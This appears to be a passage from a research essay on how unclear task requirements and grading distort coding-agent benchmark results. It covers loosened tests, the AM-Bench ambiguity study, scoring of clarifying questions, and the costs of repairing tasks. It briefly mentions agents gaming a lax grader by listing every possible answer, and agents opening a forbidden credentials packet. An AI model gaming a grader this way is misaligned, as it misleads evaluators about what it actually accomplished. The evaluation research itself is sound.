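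Flagged tasks might just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen their tests. They then regraded 2,186 fixes that had originally failed, and 61% passed. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed. Most of the fixes that passed this time came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks, the fixes they inspected had missed a related case. Some of the 61% are therefore probably wrong too.

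Their counts give a rough upper limit on how much of a real gain the strict tests could miss. If all the newly passing fixes were correct, the original tests had accepted only about 45% of the correct fixes for flagged tasks, so a real gain of 10 points on those tasks would appear as about 4.5 points. Counting all the newly passing fixes would also add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the 30 submissions and change the rank of 28.

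### Removing information from the same task

Audits show that criteria are unclear, but they don't measure how the same agent would have done with a clear request. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison, using a complete version of 48 tasks and six variants of each in which the goal, the context or the rules were ambiguous or missing. Five models each ran every version three times in each of four scaffolds, for a total of 20,160 runs. The grader always applied the requirements of the complete version, and a run succeeded only if the agent finished the work and broke none of the rules.

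| Version of the request | Finished the work | Succeeded | Tokens per run | Estimated success if questions got answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | 107,000 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 25.0% | 127,000 | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 120,000 | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 27.8% | 181,000 | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 166,000 | 29.1% |
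| Ambiguous rules | 72.3% | 33.7% | 126,000 | 36.8% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 0.0% | 138,000 | 3.2% |

In one task, the complete request is to count the lines in a file. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary", but the grader still expects the line count. An agent could write an accurate summary of the contents, check it carefully and still fail. Across all tasks, agents succeeded a third as often with an ambiguous goal as with the complete request. If each request had two equally plausible readings, we would expect them to succeed half as often. The drop was larger partly because many requests allow more than two readings and partly because some agents stopped to ask.

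When instructions omit a rule, checking can cause an agent to fail. In a task about scheduling a meeting, the complete version forbids the agent to open a "validation packet" because it contains protected credentials. The incomplete version omits the ban and tells the agent to use any validation material that seems useful. The grader still counts opening the packet as a violation, so an agent that looks for evidence before submitting is more likely to fail. Because this request encourages the forbidden step, the 0% success rate is an extreme case, not the typical effect of leaving out a rule.

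Ambiguous context increased token use by 69% while success fell by almost 49 points. Agents probably used some of the extra tokens to compare possible sources. A test of larger token budgets on such tasks would therefore partly measure how well agents search for information that the user could have supplied in a sentence.

Unclear requests also changed which models did best. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete requests, but their average success rates over the six other versions ranked fourth and fifth.

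### Asking instead of guessing

An agent that can't tell which of two readings the user means could ask. Suppose it does the work correctly 80% of the time once it knows the right reading. Guessing then succeeds 40% of the time, while asking succeeds 80% of the time but interrupts the user. On a clear task, the interruption gains nothing. It makes sense for the agent to look for the answer in its files first, and to ask if it still doesn't know and the readings would lead to different results. Asking is especially worthwhile before an action the agent can't undo.

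*AM-Bench* never answers the agent's questions. If the agent asks and then stops, the main score counts the run as unfinished, which treats a sensible question the same as giving up. Huang and colleagues therefore calculate a second score. For each run in which the agent asked a question, they replace the result with the average from three runs of the complete version, using the same model and scaffold. If the agent solved two of those three, the run with the question counts as two-thirds of a success.

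With this adjustment, success on tasks with a missing goal rises from 12.5% to 36.6%. The size of the gain suggests that agents asked in only about a third of these runs, which is the main reason success stays well below 76.5%. Missing rules are harder to ask about because nothing in the request shows that a rule is missing, and the adjustment adds only about 3 points for those tasks. The adjustment is optimistic because it assumes the user supplies everything the agent needs, and it ignores the burden of the exchange and any rules the agent broke before asking.

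How a benchmark scores agents' clarifying questions can reverse a comparison. On incomplete requests, agents in the NullClaw scaffold asked questions in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three scaffolds. Their success rate was 2.3 points lower than that of agents in the Codex scaffold under the main score, but 6.4 points higher under the adjusted score. A self-check that led agents to ask more often could appear harmful or helpful, depending on the score. To avoid this, a developer can separately report the share of runs in which agents asked questions, or have a simulated user reply. Huang and colleagues decided against simulated replies because the results would then depend on how the simulated user answered.

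### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to state the missing requirement. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89. One task was to list the applications on a Mac, and two agents reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample", but the task never said to remove ".app", so the repaired version states that requirement. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then wrote code from the new text alone, and the repair counted only if that code passed the tests.

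Such repairs take a lot of work. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 suspect tasks, or about two hours per task. Stating a requirement can also give away the solution, and Dan and colleagues discarded tasks where it would have. Only 141 of the 480 tasks they repaired or discarded had unstated requirements. The largest group had faults in the grading software or the test environment.

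Automating the repairs saves labour, but many attempts fail. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) used models to audit SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks for coding agents. The models had to prove each suspected grading error by running code, then add the missing requirement to the task. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit and a check for leaked solutions.

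A developer can instead make the grader accept every reasonable reading, as the Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends for tasks where an agent changes data or settings. This raises the share of good results that the grader accepts, but it can also let more bad ones through. One of the tests that Aggarwal and Hu loosened would accept the wrong file path "/tmp/pylint" because it only checked that the path was absolute and named pylint. In the formula, loosening a test brings the measured gain closer to the real one only if a rises by more than b. The grader should also require a single answer, because otherwise an agent can pass by listing every possibility.

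Reporting results separately for clear and disputed tasks takes less work than repairing the disputed ones. But someone has to label the disputed tasks before seeing how the self-check performed, or they may exclude inconvenient failures. Akkil and colleagues note that the makers of Browser Use removed 55 WebVoyager tasks as "impossible", although many were only difficult. *One to More, More to One* (2026) sets a better example. It excludes 113 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, gives the number removed for each reason and publishes the full list. Splitting the results also makes them noisier, since each group has fewer tasks.

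A developer can also recalculate the effect on the clear tasks alone. When *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed tasks with major flaws from SWE-bench Verified, one Claude Opus 4.5 agent's score rose from 79.2% to 84.1%. Removing tasks with minor flaws as well raised it to 90.8%. Both filters changed the ranking of the leading agents.

But a clean subset is also easier, which affects whether a check seems worthwhile. By Aggarwal and Hu's figures, the 30 best submissions solved an average of about 75% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 88% of its unflagged tasks. The check from the earlier example, which corrects 30% of wrong results and corrupts 5% of right ones, would add almost 4 points to a 75% success rate but subtract about 1 from an 88% rate. The developer therefore has to measure both of the check's rates again on the clean tasks rather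 than reuse those from the full benchmark.

A clean benchmark may also leave little room for improvement. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks, so a self-check could add at most 0.6 percentage points. The effect is still measurable in weaker models. For three open-weight models, Dan and colleagues found that testing the code after the last edit was associated with about twice the odds of success, after adjusting for the scaffold, the programming language and the length of the run. This is only a correlation, and successful agents may simply have had time left for a final test.

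### The case for keeping vague requests

People often give agents vague instructions, so a benchmark that removes them leaves out part of the job. Scale Labs, which publishes SWE-Bench Pro, criticised earlier benchmarks for removing ambiguous problems, which it said "doesn't reflect a real developer's workflow". The *AM-Bench* results support this criticism, since the models that did best with complete requests did worst with incomplete ones. A self-check might be most useful for noticing that a request is unclear, which a benchmark with only clear requests can't measure.

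This is a good reason to keep vague requests, but it doesn't justify vague grading. An ambiguous request can still have a clear success criterion, as in the earlier task where the agent had to ask which "Manager Zhang" to notify. It is also unrealistic to hold an agent to a hidden requirement when it has no one to ask. OpenAI points out that the bug reports behind these benchmarks often came out of long discussions between a project's maintainers and contributors, which the agent can't join.

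A developer can measure how well an agent carries out instructions and how well it works out what the user wants by running complete and vague versions of each task, with and without the self-check. The grader for the vague version should accept any reasonable reading or, where the difference matters, require the agent to ask a clarifying question. If the check raises success from 70% to 80% on complete requests but only from 30% to 32% on vague ones, it mainly helps the agent carry out instructions. If success stays at 70% on complete requests and rises from 30% to 45% on vague ones, the check helps the agent work out what the user wants. This takes twice as many runs as testing one version, and someone has to write the second set of requests.
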